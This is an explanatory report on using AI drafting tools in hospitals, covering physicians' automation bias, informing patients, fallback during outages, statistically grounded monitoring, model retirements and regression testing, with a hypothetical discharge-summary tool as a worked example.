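Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians found the drafts trustworthy. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that physicians sent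 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

This was a small simulation of a different task, but it shows why a hospital shouldn't assume that review will catch nearly every error. The invented hospital's validation test could not rule out 200 seriously wrong drafts a year. If the tool produced that many, reviewers with the same miss rate would let about 130 reach family doctors uncorrected.

General training in AI doesn't eliminate automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the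 six suggestions. This group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half, after adjustment. If the difference came entirely from the three flawed cases, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. The course didn't prevent this loss, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because all the participants had taken it.

Experience partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, and doctors might similarly come to trust a new tool before it makes its first serious mistake.

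Omissions are particularly hard to catch because, as Sorin and Klang (2026) point out, the note doesn't show them. They add that once an error is in the record, it can spread to later notes, referrals and AI summaries. The discharge tool could help by listing stopped drugs, pending results and recommended scans separately beside the draft. Ordinary software can take some of these items directly from the record.

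Josephson (2026), in *AI governance has to follow the work*, asks whether reviewers can see the source, see where the system is uncertain and correct a suggestion before it enters the workflow. Reviewers also need time; in simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Sarah Preum warns that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor". Her team found that adapting drafts to each physician's way of communicating reduced editing by 26%.

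Training should therefore include practice in finding errors. At the hypothetical hospital, each doctor reviews ten drafts alongside the patients' records. Some drafts contain a deliberately wrong dose or omit a follow-up test, and doctors see which errors they missed immediately after the review. The exercise takes longer than Duke's course, and nobody has yet shown that it helps doctors catch more errors on the wards. The hospital can check this by comparing signed summaries with the records.

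### What patients are told

The rules on telling patients are clearest for ambient scribes, which record patients' voices. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that NHS England doesn't require explicit consent when clinicians use a scribe for a patient's own care, but expects openness. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires clinicians to tell patients about the scribe at the start of the session. The suggested wording explains that the tool records the conversation and drafts notes, that the clinician will check them, and that the tool makes no decisions about care. Clinicians must respect a patient's decision to refuse.

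In a 2025 pilot in England, clinicians typically asked patients for explicit consent before they started recording (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026, *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*). Vanderbilt also told its clinicians to obtain consent. Asking takes little time and lets the patient ask for part of the conversation not to be recorded.

Patients may never learn about a tool that drafts from the record unless the hospital tells them, because there is no microphone to prompt this conversation. The invented hospital explains the discharge tool in its admission leaflet and privacy notice, and lets patients ask their doctor to write the summary without it. It also adds a line to each summary stating that software drafted the text and a named doctor reviewed it. NHS England recommends similar wording for letters written with a scribe. The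 line may also prompt the family doctor to look more closely at the medication changes.

Such a statement is true only if the doctor has reviewed the draft. Medical Economics (2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health in which clinicians signed nearly 15% of AI-drafted notes without editing them. The signatures alone can't show whether anyone read those notes.

### Working without the tool

Staff need a way to work without the system when it is down, switched off or refused by a patient. NHS England gives 99.9% availability as an example of a contract target, which still allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. An outage of the discharge tool would be a modest inconvenience. The hospital discharges about 55 patients a day, so if each draft saves three minutes, a full day without the tool would add less than three hours to the doctors' combined workload.

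A partial failure is more dangerous than a complete one. If the laboratory feed stops but the tool continues to produce drafts, the drafts may look normal but lack the latest results. The software should stop drafting when a required source is missing and display the reason to the doctor. With screening tools, staff may take an empty list to mean that no patients need attention. The list should show when it was last updated, and someone has to review the patients it missed during an outage.

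Staff may also improvise during an outage. Before the pilot that Cresswell and colleagues studied, many clinicians were informally using scribes outside the EHR and pasting the results into patients' records. A doctor who is used to having a draft might paste notes into a public chatbot. The fallback instructions should therefore list the tools that are off limits and explain where to find the old template.

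The old way of working also depends on skills that people can lose. An article in Medical Economics warns that doctors who rely on AI for documentation may get worse at it, just as endoscopists have lost skill after working with AI during colonoscopies. New residents may never have written a discharge summary unaided. The invented hospital therefore switches the tool off for one weekday every three months and reviews the summaries written that day. If residents leave out more essential facts than doctors did before the hospital had the tool, the hospital gives the residents regular practice in writing summaries themselves.

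## Monitoring after release

Tests before release measure how a tool performs at that time, but patients' records, staff habits and the surrounding software keep changing. At UW Health, a Wisconsin health system that uses an AI scribe, the accuracy of documentation for diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35% after a change to a note template. Routine monitoring revealed the drop, and the team redesigned the template and retrained users, according to Wang and Wang (2026) in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*.

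### Integrity, performance and impact

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care monitors its AI systems. Each system has a monitoring plan that covers system integrity (whether the software runs properly), performance (whether its output is accurate) and impact (whether clinicians and patients still benefit). For each, the plan lists the measures, when to review them, who has to act if they change and what that person should do.

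Stanford monitors integrity by logging the response time, token count and any error code for every request made by its fixed tasks. Errors were rare in the first 7,500 or so runs. Engineers are responsible for this monitoring, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the framework. They need immediate alerts, because a broken data feed can affect every patient that day. They repair the connection, or stop the task until the connection works.

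To monitor performance, Stanford asks clinicians whether they agree with a fixed task's output and adds their answers to the reference set. Clinicians agreed for 81% of patients flagged for hospice care and 78% of surgical patients flagged for extra care from a hospital physician. This feedback covers only flagged patients, so the hospital also has to check a sample of unflagged patients for any the software missed. OwnYourAI assigns performance monitoring to data scientists and clinical informatics specialists, who might rewrite the prompt or replace the model if accuracy falls.

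Stanford monitors a tool's impact by tracking what happens after it is used. Only 20% of the patients whom clinicians confirmed as possible hospice candidates were referred to inpatient hospice care. Some may have declined or not yet been ready, but the gap shows that an accurate screen can still change little. OwnYourAI says the tool's business owner and data analysts are responsible for impact. It also reports that one review led Stanford to change the workflow around its screen for arterial disease in the legs, after which more of the flagged patients got a diagnostic work-up.

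The review interval depends on how quickly a problem can appear and how much harm it can do before the next review. OwnYourAI lists monthly, quarterly and yearly reviews. Technical failures need continuous checks, while a change in readmissions may take many months to show.

A poorly chosen measure can hide a problem for years. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model for predicting readmissions after heart failure that met the usual accuracy standard. It ranked patients reasonably well, but most of those it flagged as high-risk were not readmitted. A care team that gets ten alerts a week will soon ignore them if only one or two are right. The oversight committee found the problem by asking how often a flag was correct, which is what matters to the nurse who receives it.

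### A monitoring plan for the discharge tool

IHI reports that some organisations make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each tool. The invented hospital uses people with similar skills but gives each measure a single owner, so that nobody waits for a colleague to act. Suppose its earlier tests found serious omissions in 2% of drafts. Its plan could look like this:

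| Object | Measure | Review | Owner | Bad result and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Failed drafts, slow responses and missing data feeds | Automatic alerts, weekly summary | IT lead | A required feed stops, or more than 2% of drafts fail in a day: stop drafting on the affected wards and call the vendor |
| Integrity | Whether all expected notes and results reach the tool, in ten old and ten recent admissions | Monthly | IT lead | Anything is missing: correct the search and recheck drafts written since the last good test |
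| Performance | Serious omissions in 60 randomly chosen drafts | Monthly | Data analyst, with two doctors as reviewers | Four or more: warn users and read another 60 within a week; suspend the tool if these also contain four or more |
| Performance | Share of draft errors that doctors correct before signing | Quarterly | Clinical safety officer | Below 50%: repeat the training in finding errors, and suspend the tool if the next quarter is no better |
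| Impact | Minutes per summary and share sent within two days | Quarterly, with a decision at six months | Head of general medicine | Less than two minutes saved and late summaries not down by a quarter: withdraw the tool |
| Impact | Harm reports and readmissions linked to a faulty summary | Each case within one working day | Head of general medicine | An error from a draft seriously harms a patient: suspend the tool at once |

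The integrity test includes recent admissions because old ones keep their old note templates and can't reveal the effect of a redesign.

The reviewers read both the draft and the signed summary. If the drafts get worse, the fault is probably in the tool or its data. If the drafts are as good as before but more errors reach family doctors, the hospital has to look at training, workload and how the draft appears on the screen.

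### ChatEHR's first three months

Shah and colleagues report that ChatEHR's 1,075 trained users opened more than 23,000 sessions in the chat window in the roughly three months after its general release. About 729 people used it for more than two weeks.

The team analysed a 10% sample of conversations from September 9 to December 1. The sample contained 719 summaries, with these results from the automated check:

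| Measure | Pilot, July 2025 | General use, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The error rate did not rise when access widened from 150 people to about 7,000, which is reassuring. But the fall from 2.49 to 2.33 is weak evidence of an improvement. Shah and colleagues give no margin of error. If the number of unsupported claims had a standard deviation of about three, which is a guess, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Users may also have asked for different kinds of summary.

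Unsupported claims were also spread unevenly across the summaries. Half the summaries had at most one, so given the overall average, the other half must have averaged at least 3.7. In the pilot, a manual review found that most errors involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done something, or the overall plan of care. Doctors who know that errors often involve dates and numbers can check those first.

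Stanford also automatically sorts questions by task to see where users report the most errors. Clinicians agreed with the sorting 73.5% of the time, so the results for each task are approximate. Among users who gave feedback, 72.6% of ratings were positive for summaries of a patient's history and 95.6% for questions about what was delaying a discharge.

By July 2026, use of ChatEHR had grown to more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to *ChatEHR*, a page maintained by Shah Lab, the research group behind the tool. The chat window accounts for 40% of usage, and automated tasks and other software connections account for the rest. The error counts above come from 2025, before most of these sessions took place.

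### What voluntary feedback misses

About 5% of ChatEHR's users give feedback, and two-thirds of it is positive. The automated check suggests far more errors than users report. If the 10% sample was typical, users received about 7,200 summaries in those 12 weeks, containing almost 17,000 unsupported claims. Many of these may have been trivial, and the check itself makes mistakes, but so little user feedback can't provide an error rate. Feedback can also dwindle, as it did at the Belgian hospital after general release.

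The biggest gap is that people report only what they notice. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system. As the researchers reduced the system's reliability in steps from 90% to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. This was a laboratory task in a single skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training, but a sudden and total failure should still be easier to notice than one extra missing drug in every 50 summaries.

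Users are especially unlikely to report omissions, and people who have stopped using the tool don't rate it. The family doctor is often best placed to find an error in a discharge summary but has no feedback button. The hypothetical hospital could print a telephone number or address for corrections on each summary.

Feedback is worth collecting because a single detailed complaint can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. But to estimate how often the tool fails, reviewers have to read a random sample of its outputs.

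### Monitoring one capability across several tools

Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring language models by groups of tasks that use the same model for a similar purpose, such as summarisation, translation, extracting data from notes, or answering questions. They argue that writing a separate plan for every use is impractical for a hospital with, say, 40 of them, and would miss faults that several tools share. Automated measures and a model judge would screen outputs often and cheaply, and people would review the flagged cases.

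The main example is an imagined hospital with three summarisation tools: one describes the course of a hospital stay, one drafts notes from visits, and one writes discharge instructions for patients. Reviewers occasionally find information missing from each tool's output, but too rarely to show a trend. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the model leaves things out if the input exceeds a certain length. The hospital then adds a step that shortens the input to all three tools.

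A hypothetical example shows why combining results from several tools helps. Suppose reviewers normally find omissions in 2% of outputs, and this month they find them in four of 100 outputs from each of three tools. For any one tool, a result at least that bad would occur by chance about 14% of the time, so it would not cause alarm. For all three together, omissions in 12 or more of 300 outputs would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

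Pooling can also make a fault harder to detect. If only the discharge tool got worse, making four omissions while the others stayed at two each, the combined total would be eight in 300. A total of at least eight would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The combined test works best when the tools share a cause of failure, and the hospital usually doesn't know in advance whether they will.

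Kellogg and colleagues concede several other limits:

- Nobody has a complete list of capabilities, or agreed thresholds and review intervals for them.
- Model judges need periodic checks against people.
- Hospitals have little insight into vendors' models.
- The fault may be in the software around the model, so a fix for one tool may not work for another.
- Central monitoring responds less well to the needs of individual departments.

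Knowing little about vendors' models is a serious obstacle for a hospital that buys its tools. If the scribe and the discharge tool come from different vendors, the hospital may not know whether they use the same model. Kellogg and colleagues suggest checking related models whenever one shows a weakness, because developers train many of them on overlapping text. That seems sensible, but their paper doesn't test whether the method finds faults sooner.

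They also accept that the riskiest uses, such as a model that recommends treatment without a person checking it, need individual monitoring, but they expect these to be a minority. The same argument applies to the discharge tool, because an omission there can do more harm than in a visit note. The invented hospital therefore samples the discharge tool's drafts separately and also adds the results to the combined count for summarisation. This adds little work, since the reviewers have already read the drafts.

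### Monitoring as a statistical test

One month of poor performance may be due to chance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that monitoring be treated as hypothesis testing, with separate tests for changes in the data and for a fall in performance.

Software can test for changes in the data without clinicians' help. For example, it could compare the length of this month's ward notes with last month's, or count the admissions that lack a pharmacist's medication list. A change is a reason to look more closely, though the drafts may be as accurate as before.

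Testing performance takes more work because someone has to decide whether each output is right. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting when systems get worse, notes that the correct answers often arrive late or are impossible to obtain. A prediction that a patient will be readmitted within 30 days can be checked once the 30 days have passed. Checking a discharge summary requires a clinician to read the record and work out what the summary should have included.

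Suppose the invented hospital wants to know if serious omissions have risen from 2% of drafts to 4%. The test starts from the assumption that the rate is still 2%, and the hospital chooses two error rates:

- If the rate is still 2%, the test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time. The test is one-sided, because the hospital is looking only for a rise.
- If the rate has reached 4%, the test should detect it 80% of the time. Statisticians call this 80% power.

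With p₀ as the old rate and p₁ as the new one, the number of drafts to review is approximately:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. For this example:

n = [(1.645 × 0.140 + 0.84 × 0.196) / 0.02]² ≈ 390

At the old rate, 390 drafts would contain about eight serious omissions, and if the rate doubled they would contain about 16. The hospital raises the alarm at 13, but will still miss a doubling about one time in five.

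Smaller changes take many more drafts to detect, about 1,400 for a rise from 2% to 3%. The formula assumes that the hospital knows the old rate precisely. If it has to estimate that rate from an earlier sample, it needs about 900 drafts in each sample to detect a rise from 2% to 4%.

At 60 drafts a month, the hospital takes six and a half months to review 390. It discharges almost 11,000 patients in that time, so a rise to 4% at the start would add more than 200 serious omissions to the drafts before the test was complete. The monthly rule in the monitoring plan, four omissions in 60 drafts, is faster but less sensitive. It has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 9% in the first month, but only a 22% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. The hospital therefore uses both. If the slower test detects a rise, the tool returns to validation.

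### The effect of repeated looks

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the hospital tests a fresh sample every quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Over two years it is 34%.

The same problem arises when a manager keeps checking the results as they come in. If the manager checks one growing sample five times at even intervals, with an alarm set at the usual 5% level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 13%. This is lower than for five separate samples, because each check includes the cases from earlier ones.

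The simplest correction is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of planned tests. With four tests a year, each would use a rate of 1.25%. The 1.645 in the formula becomes 2.24, and the sample size per test rises from 390 to about 570.

A cumulative sum chart suits continuous monitoring better because it needs no fixed review date. The hospital keeps a running score that rises by 0.69 for each draft with a serious omission and falls by 0.02 for each draft without one, but never drops below zero. These steps come from how much more or less likely each result is at a 4% omission rate than at 2%. It takes about 34 drafts without a serious omission to offset one that has one, so a cluster of omissions raises the score quickly. An alarm sounds when the score crosses a limit, which an analyst sets by simulating how often false alarms would occur.

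The right response to an alarm also depends on how often alarms are false. The monthly rule has about a 3% chance of a false alarm each month, and roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one over a year. The first response is therefore to warn users and read more drafts, which is much less disruptive than suspending a good tool.

If the hospital reviews extra drafts from small groups, such as patients who needed an interpreter, it should exclude those extra drafts from the overall rate or adjust for the groups' larger share of the sample.

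### How often hospitals monitor

ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Healthcare Dive reports that 79% of those hospitals evaluated or monitored it after implementation. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, gives 58.1% for US hospitals in the same year. The two figures are probably compatible, because 79% of the hospitals using predictive AI is about 56% of all hospitals.

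A hospital counts as monitoring in these figures even if it checks only one of its models. ASTP found that fewer hospitals monitored most or all of their models. According to the systematic review, most hospitals that monitored did not check for drift continuously. The survey also covers predictive AI, for which methods are more mature than for language models.

*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, which drew on interviews, found that most institutions used ad hoc monitoring methods. A senior informatics physician at a major academic centre recalled that the centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier. It then began checking its tools once a year, reasoning that this was better than nothing. IHI reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews instead of automated dashboards.

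Clinicians' involvement may also end at launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. This does not establish that such oversight was entirely absent, as Yesil concludes, because a study may not describe everything the hospital did, and many studies end soon after launch. But if oversight had been a major part of these projects, at least some of the studies would presumably have mentioned it.

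There is little published evidence on whether monitoring works. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 relevant studies up to February 2026. Few examined systems in live use, and radiology in rich countries dominated. The review classified the studies of language models as tests of safety before deployment, so they provide no evidence about live monitoring. It left out preprints and hospitals' own reports, where much of the early experience with language models appears. It also notes that if staff prevent an outcome that a predictive tool forecast, the prediction looks wrong, so a successful tool can seem to be getting worse.

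Manufacturers often release AI healthcare tools without a plan to monitor them. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Cost and small hospitals

When planning, the invented hospital estimated that reading 60 drafts a month would cost $21,600 a year. Hospitals have little published evidence for budgeting this work. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which 57% reported operating costs and only 28% reported implementation costs.

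Monitoring costs small hospitals more per patient, because the sample needed to detect a given change hardly depends on the number of patients. At 15 minutes per draft and $120 an hour, reviewing 390 drafts costs $11,700. Done once a year, this costs about 59 cents per discharge at a hospital with 20,000 annual discharges, but $5.85 at one with 2,000. The smaller hospital would also have to review about a fifth of its summaries. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that effort and cost are a problem for health systems with limited resources.

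A small hospital can start with a short list of measures. *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) chose an initial set of feasible measures for its AI scribe, prioritizing safety, equity and workflow. The team collected measures from published studies, then used a quick consensus process to choose among them. IHI's minimum is a fixed review interval, specified measures and thresholds for deciding whether to keep the tool.

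A hospital with 2,000 discharges a year could monitor the discharge tool by automating the integrity checks, investigating every harm report and reading 15 drafts a month. That sample would reveal only gross failures, so the hospital would depend on its vendor or other hospitals for evidence about rarer ones. If nobody can provide that evidence, the hospital should reconsider using a high-risk tool.

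### Shared logs and pooled monitoring

Ten small hospitals with the same product could review the 390 drafts they need by taking 39 each, which would take each hospital about ten hours. Pooling results is even more useful for rare faults. A fault that affects one draft in 10,000 would occur about twice a year at the invented hospital, where staff might not connect the two cases. Across 50 hospitals of that size, it would occur about 100 times a year.

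Hospitals can combine results only if they record the same things in the same way. Kellogg and colleagues recommend building on MedLog, a proposed standard for logging each use of clinical AI, by also recording the capability each task relies on. They envisage a "monitoring commons" in which institutions share errors and solutions, along with a national database of problems with language models. They say this would not require hospitals to share patient data or models. Hospitals would still have to agree on definitions, since a combined rate of serious errors means little if one hospital counts a missing follow-up appointment as serious and another doesn't.

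The UK's Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) encourages radiology departments to enter newly deployed AI devices in its national registry. A hospital that finds a fault can use such a registry to see which others may have the same product, although the registry doesn't measure errors. The RCR also encourages departments to publish their audit templates for others to use, and advises each department to name one person who is responsible for monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director.

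Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues propose that developers track drift and system stability while hospitals check safety in the clinical workflow. They warn that monitoring across organisations may be limited because each organisation holds its data separately. Pooling data can't replace local checks, because a broken laboratory feed at one hospital would barely change the average across 50 hospitals.

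## Maintenance: updates, change control and retirement

Monitoring finds problems after they have reached users. Many of these problems begin with a planned change, such as a new model version or a redesigned note template, which a hospital can test first if it hears about it in time. Change control is the procedure for doing this. Hearing about the change is often the hard part, because the person making it may work for another company or not realise that the tool depends on what they are changing.

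### What changes under a running system

| Change | Who knows first | How the hospital finds out |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model's developer, then the tool's vendor | The vendor's notice, or the version number in the logs |
| Withdrawal of a model | The developer and the company that hosts the model | Published retirement dates, which someone has to check regularly |
| Prompts | Whoever edits them, at the vendor or in the hospital | The version record, release notes or a regression test |
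| Retrieval sources | The staff who manage the documents or data feeds | A log of additions and deletions |
| EHR fields and note templates | The EHR team | The EHR team's change calendar, or fresh copies of test patients' records |
| Clinical guidelines | Specialists in the field | A named clinician who reviews the reference answers |
| Users' habits | Often nobody | Usage logs, and comparisons of drafts with signed documents |

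A version number in the logs helps only if it always refers to the same model. Microsoft, which hosts models from OpenAI and other developers, says the weights (the model's internal values) of a generally available version are fixed. A name such as "gpt-chat-latest" could refer to a different model next month, so the hospital should ask its vendor to use a dated version.

A new guideline can make test results misleading even if the software stays the same. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, warn that a model may keep applying outdated diagnostic criteria. If the reference answers in the regression test also follow the old guideline, the model will pass despite being out of date. This risk is greater for a tool that recommends treatment than for the discharge tool, which reports decisions doctors have already made.

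### When a developer withdraws a model

Developers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones, and requests to a retired model fail. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on November 30, which was 14 months after the date in the model's version name.

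OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and at least three months' for specialised variants, but warns that it may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. GPT-4.1 seems to belong to the six-month group, yet OpenAI gave only three months' notice, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027.

The company that hosts a model may set an earlier retirement date than the model's developer. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* gives November 30, 2026 for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic won't retire before July 24, 2027. The hospital therefore needs to know who hosts the model as well as who made it. Developers email retirement notices to their direct customers, usually the tool's vendor. If the vendor takes 30 days of a 60-day notice period to choose a replacement, the hospital has 30 days left to test it.

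Microsoft normally retires a model 18 months after launch and grants no extensions. On its standard service, it moves customers to a replacement automatically unless they opt out. On March 31, 2026, it moved users of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not been available on the regional version of that service until then, so a hospital that had to keep its data in one region could not have tested it there before the switch.

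A customer who opts out of automatic upgrades keeps the old model until its retirement date, when the tool stops working. For high-risk or regulated uses, Microsoft's community site recommends manual upgrades with explicit certification. That suits the discharge tool because a day without it adds little work for the invented hospital's doctors, while an untested model could put errors into 55 summaries a day.

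Developers also withdraw features other than the models themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its latest interface. This setting controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and software that still sends it through that interface gets an error message. OpenAI set November 30, 2026, as the closing date for its stored prompts and evaluation tools, so hospitals should keep their own copies of prompts and tests.

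### A model swap, step by step

Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical hospital's discharge tool announces that the model behind it will be retired in 60 days and proposes a newer one. The hospital already has clinicians' scores for the current version on its 300 locked cases.

The team first describes the full change, here a new model with the same prompt and no temperature setting. It then grades the harm the change could cause. A new button colour needs only a quick check, and a reworded prompt needs a regression test. A new model needs a regression test followed by a limited release, because it could alter every sentence of a draft. If the tool were an authorised medical device, the manufacturer might have a predetermined change control plan that covers replacing the model. For other tools, the hospital relies on its own procedure and its contract.

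Zhou recommends a frozen set of regression tests that covers the main tasks and past failures. The team should rerun it whenever the model, the prompt, the search ranking or much of the document collection changes. The team checks the new drafts for new errors and lost safeguards, such as a missing warning about two conflicting doses. The wording can differ from the old drafts. If two doctors each score 300 drafts at 15 minutes per draft, the test takes 150 hours of their time and costs $18,000. The hospital should budget for a test roughly every year, given how long models last.

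Before it sees any results, the team sets these limits:

- The share of drafts that omit an essential fact must not rise.
- It must not rise by more than five percentage points in any of six groups of patients chosen in advance.
- No fault that the vendor has already fixed may return.

Zhou also advises linking each limit to an action, such as blocking the release or requiring further review.

The amount that doctors edit a new model's drafts would be a poor limit, since a model whose drafts they rarely change may simply be more persuasive. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot on 100 general medicine admissions in which residents edited a smaller share of AI-generated hospital-course summaries than of physician-written ones, but senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI-generated ones.

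### When the average improves and one group gets worse

The invented test gives these results:

| Patients | Cases | Old model: drafts missing an essential fact | New model: drafts missing an essential fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on one ward | 240 | 48 (20%) | 21 (9%) |
| Moved between wards | 60 | 12 (20%) | 21 (35%) |
| All | 300 | 60 (20%) | 42 (14%) |

The new model easily passes the first limit but fails the second. This result is plausible because optimising a model for one purpose can make it worse at another. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, long superseded, changed its answers to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them months later. Some of these changes may have been ordinary variation between runs.

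The team first checks whether the result for patients who moved between wards could be due to chance. Both models drafted summaries for the same 60 patients. In 12 cases only the new model omitted an essential fact, and in three only the old one did. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. With six groups, though, the chance of at least one such split is about 19%, so the team tests 100 new patients who moved between wards. Only the new model fails in 18 cases and only the old one in four, a result that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The team finds in the logs that the earlier wards' notes reached the new model, so the fault is in how the model uses them.

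If a fifth of the hospital's 20,000 annual discharges involve a move between wards, the new model would produce 1,800 fewer incomplete drafts a year for patients who stayed on one ward but 600 more for those who moved. The net reduction of 1,200 is a reason to accept it, but patients who move often have more complicated care, and their family doctors depend more on the summary. The hospital therefore approves the new model only for patients who stayed on one ward and hides the button for everyone else while the vendor revises the prompt. That revision is another change, so it needs its own test on cases the vendor hasn't seen.

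Next, two wards use the new version for two weeks, which is long enough to reveal missing data or slow responses. The old version stays available, so the head of general medicine can switch back within minutes. Switching back is possible only until the old model is shut down, so the limited release should end by about day 45. After day 60, the hospital can fall back only on another model it has already tested or on writing summaries by hand. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

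The last step is to record the decision. The record lists both versions, the results for each group, the person who approved the change, and what the vendor must show before the button returns for patients who moved. Without it, someone might later mistake the missing button for a bug and restore it.

### Regression testing at Canvas Medical

The fullest published example of repeated testing is the Hyperscribe study by Shah and colleagues at Canvas Medical, a different team from the one that built ChatEHR. Canvas, which makes Hyperscribe, employed or contracted the people who ran the study and paid for the clinicians' work. It has published the software's code and plans to release the test data, so others will be able to check the results.

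The test set has 823 cases, of which 736 came from real visits and 87 were synthetic. The real visits involved only 168 patients, so the set contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, two for each case. To write each rubric, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, picked the best and worst of three to five Hyperscribe notes, and wrote weighted criteria for a good one. A language model then scored both notes three times. Canvas accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

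This filter removes rubrics that don't distinguish good notes from bad ones. It also favours criteria that the scoring model can apply, and clinicians said treatment plans were hard to turn into criteria. The test may therefore be weakest on the treatment plan, which is the part of the note that matters most for safety.

Canvas ran seven versions on every case, producing ten notes per case each time:

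| Version | Main change | Median score | Lowest quarter of notes scored below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | Prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | Output structure | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| 4 | Detection by note section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 5 | Newer models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

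Nearly all the improvement came with the newer models. Regression tests can also check whether a cheaper version maintains quality. The sixth version cut model costs by an estimated 20% to 30%, and without the test Canvas could not have known that there was no measurable loss of quality.

Medians can hide serious faults. In the last three versions, three-quarters of notes scored at least 80%, but the standard deviation was still about 28 points, so some notes must have scored very badly. Medians can also hide improvements. Canvas rewrote a prompt and changed its speech-recognition supplier to stop Hyperscribe from attributing relatives' problems to patients, and complaints about this fell, though Canvas can't tell which of the two changes helped. Correcting a fault that affects a few notes in a hundred hardly moves the median, so each known fault needs its own test.

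Clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics, including training, which comes to about $92,000 at the roughly $100 an hour implied by the study's cost per rubric. Testing a version then cost about $3,600 in model fees, compared with $18,000 for manual scoring at the hypothetical hospital. The saving depends on keeping the rubrics up to date and on using a model judge, which can miss rarer errors.

The study's live pipeline used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1. Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own service, and OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 in January 2027. Canvas therefore can't keep running the system that scored about 95% without changing it, and each replacement model needs the same test.

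### What 107 comments can show

Canvas also collected 107 comments from users between September and December 2025. The share reporting errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% in December, and the share containing praise rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their cycle of feedback, correction and retesting works.

The mix of comments probably changed. The percentages are consistent with as few as 14 comments in September (11 about errors) and 20 in December (six about errors). Even with so few comments, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the comments were independent.

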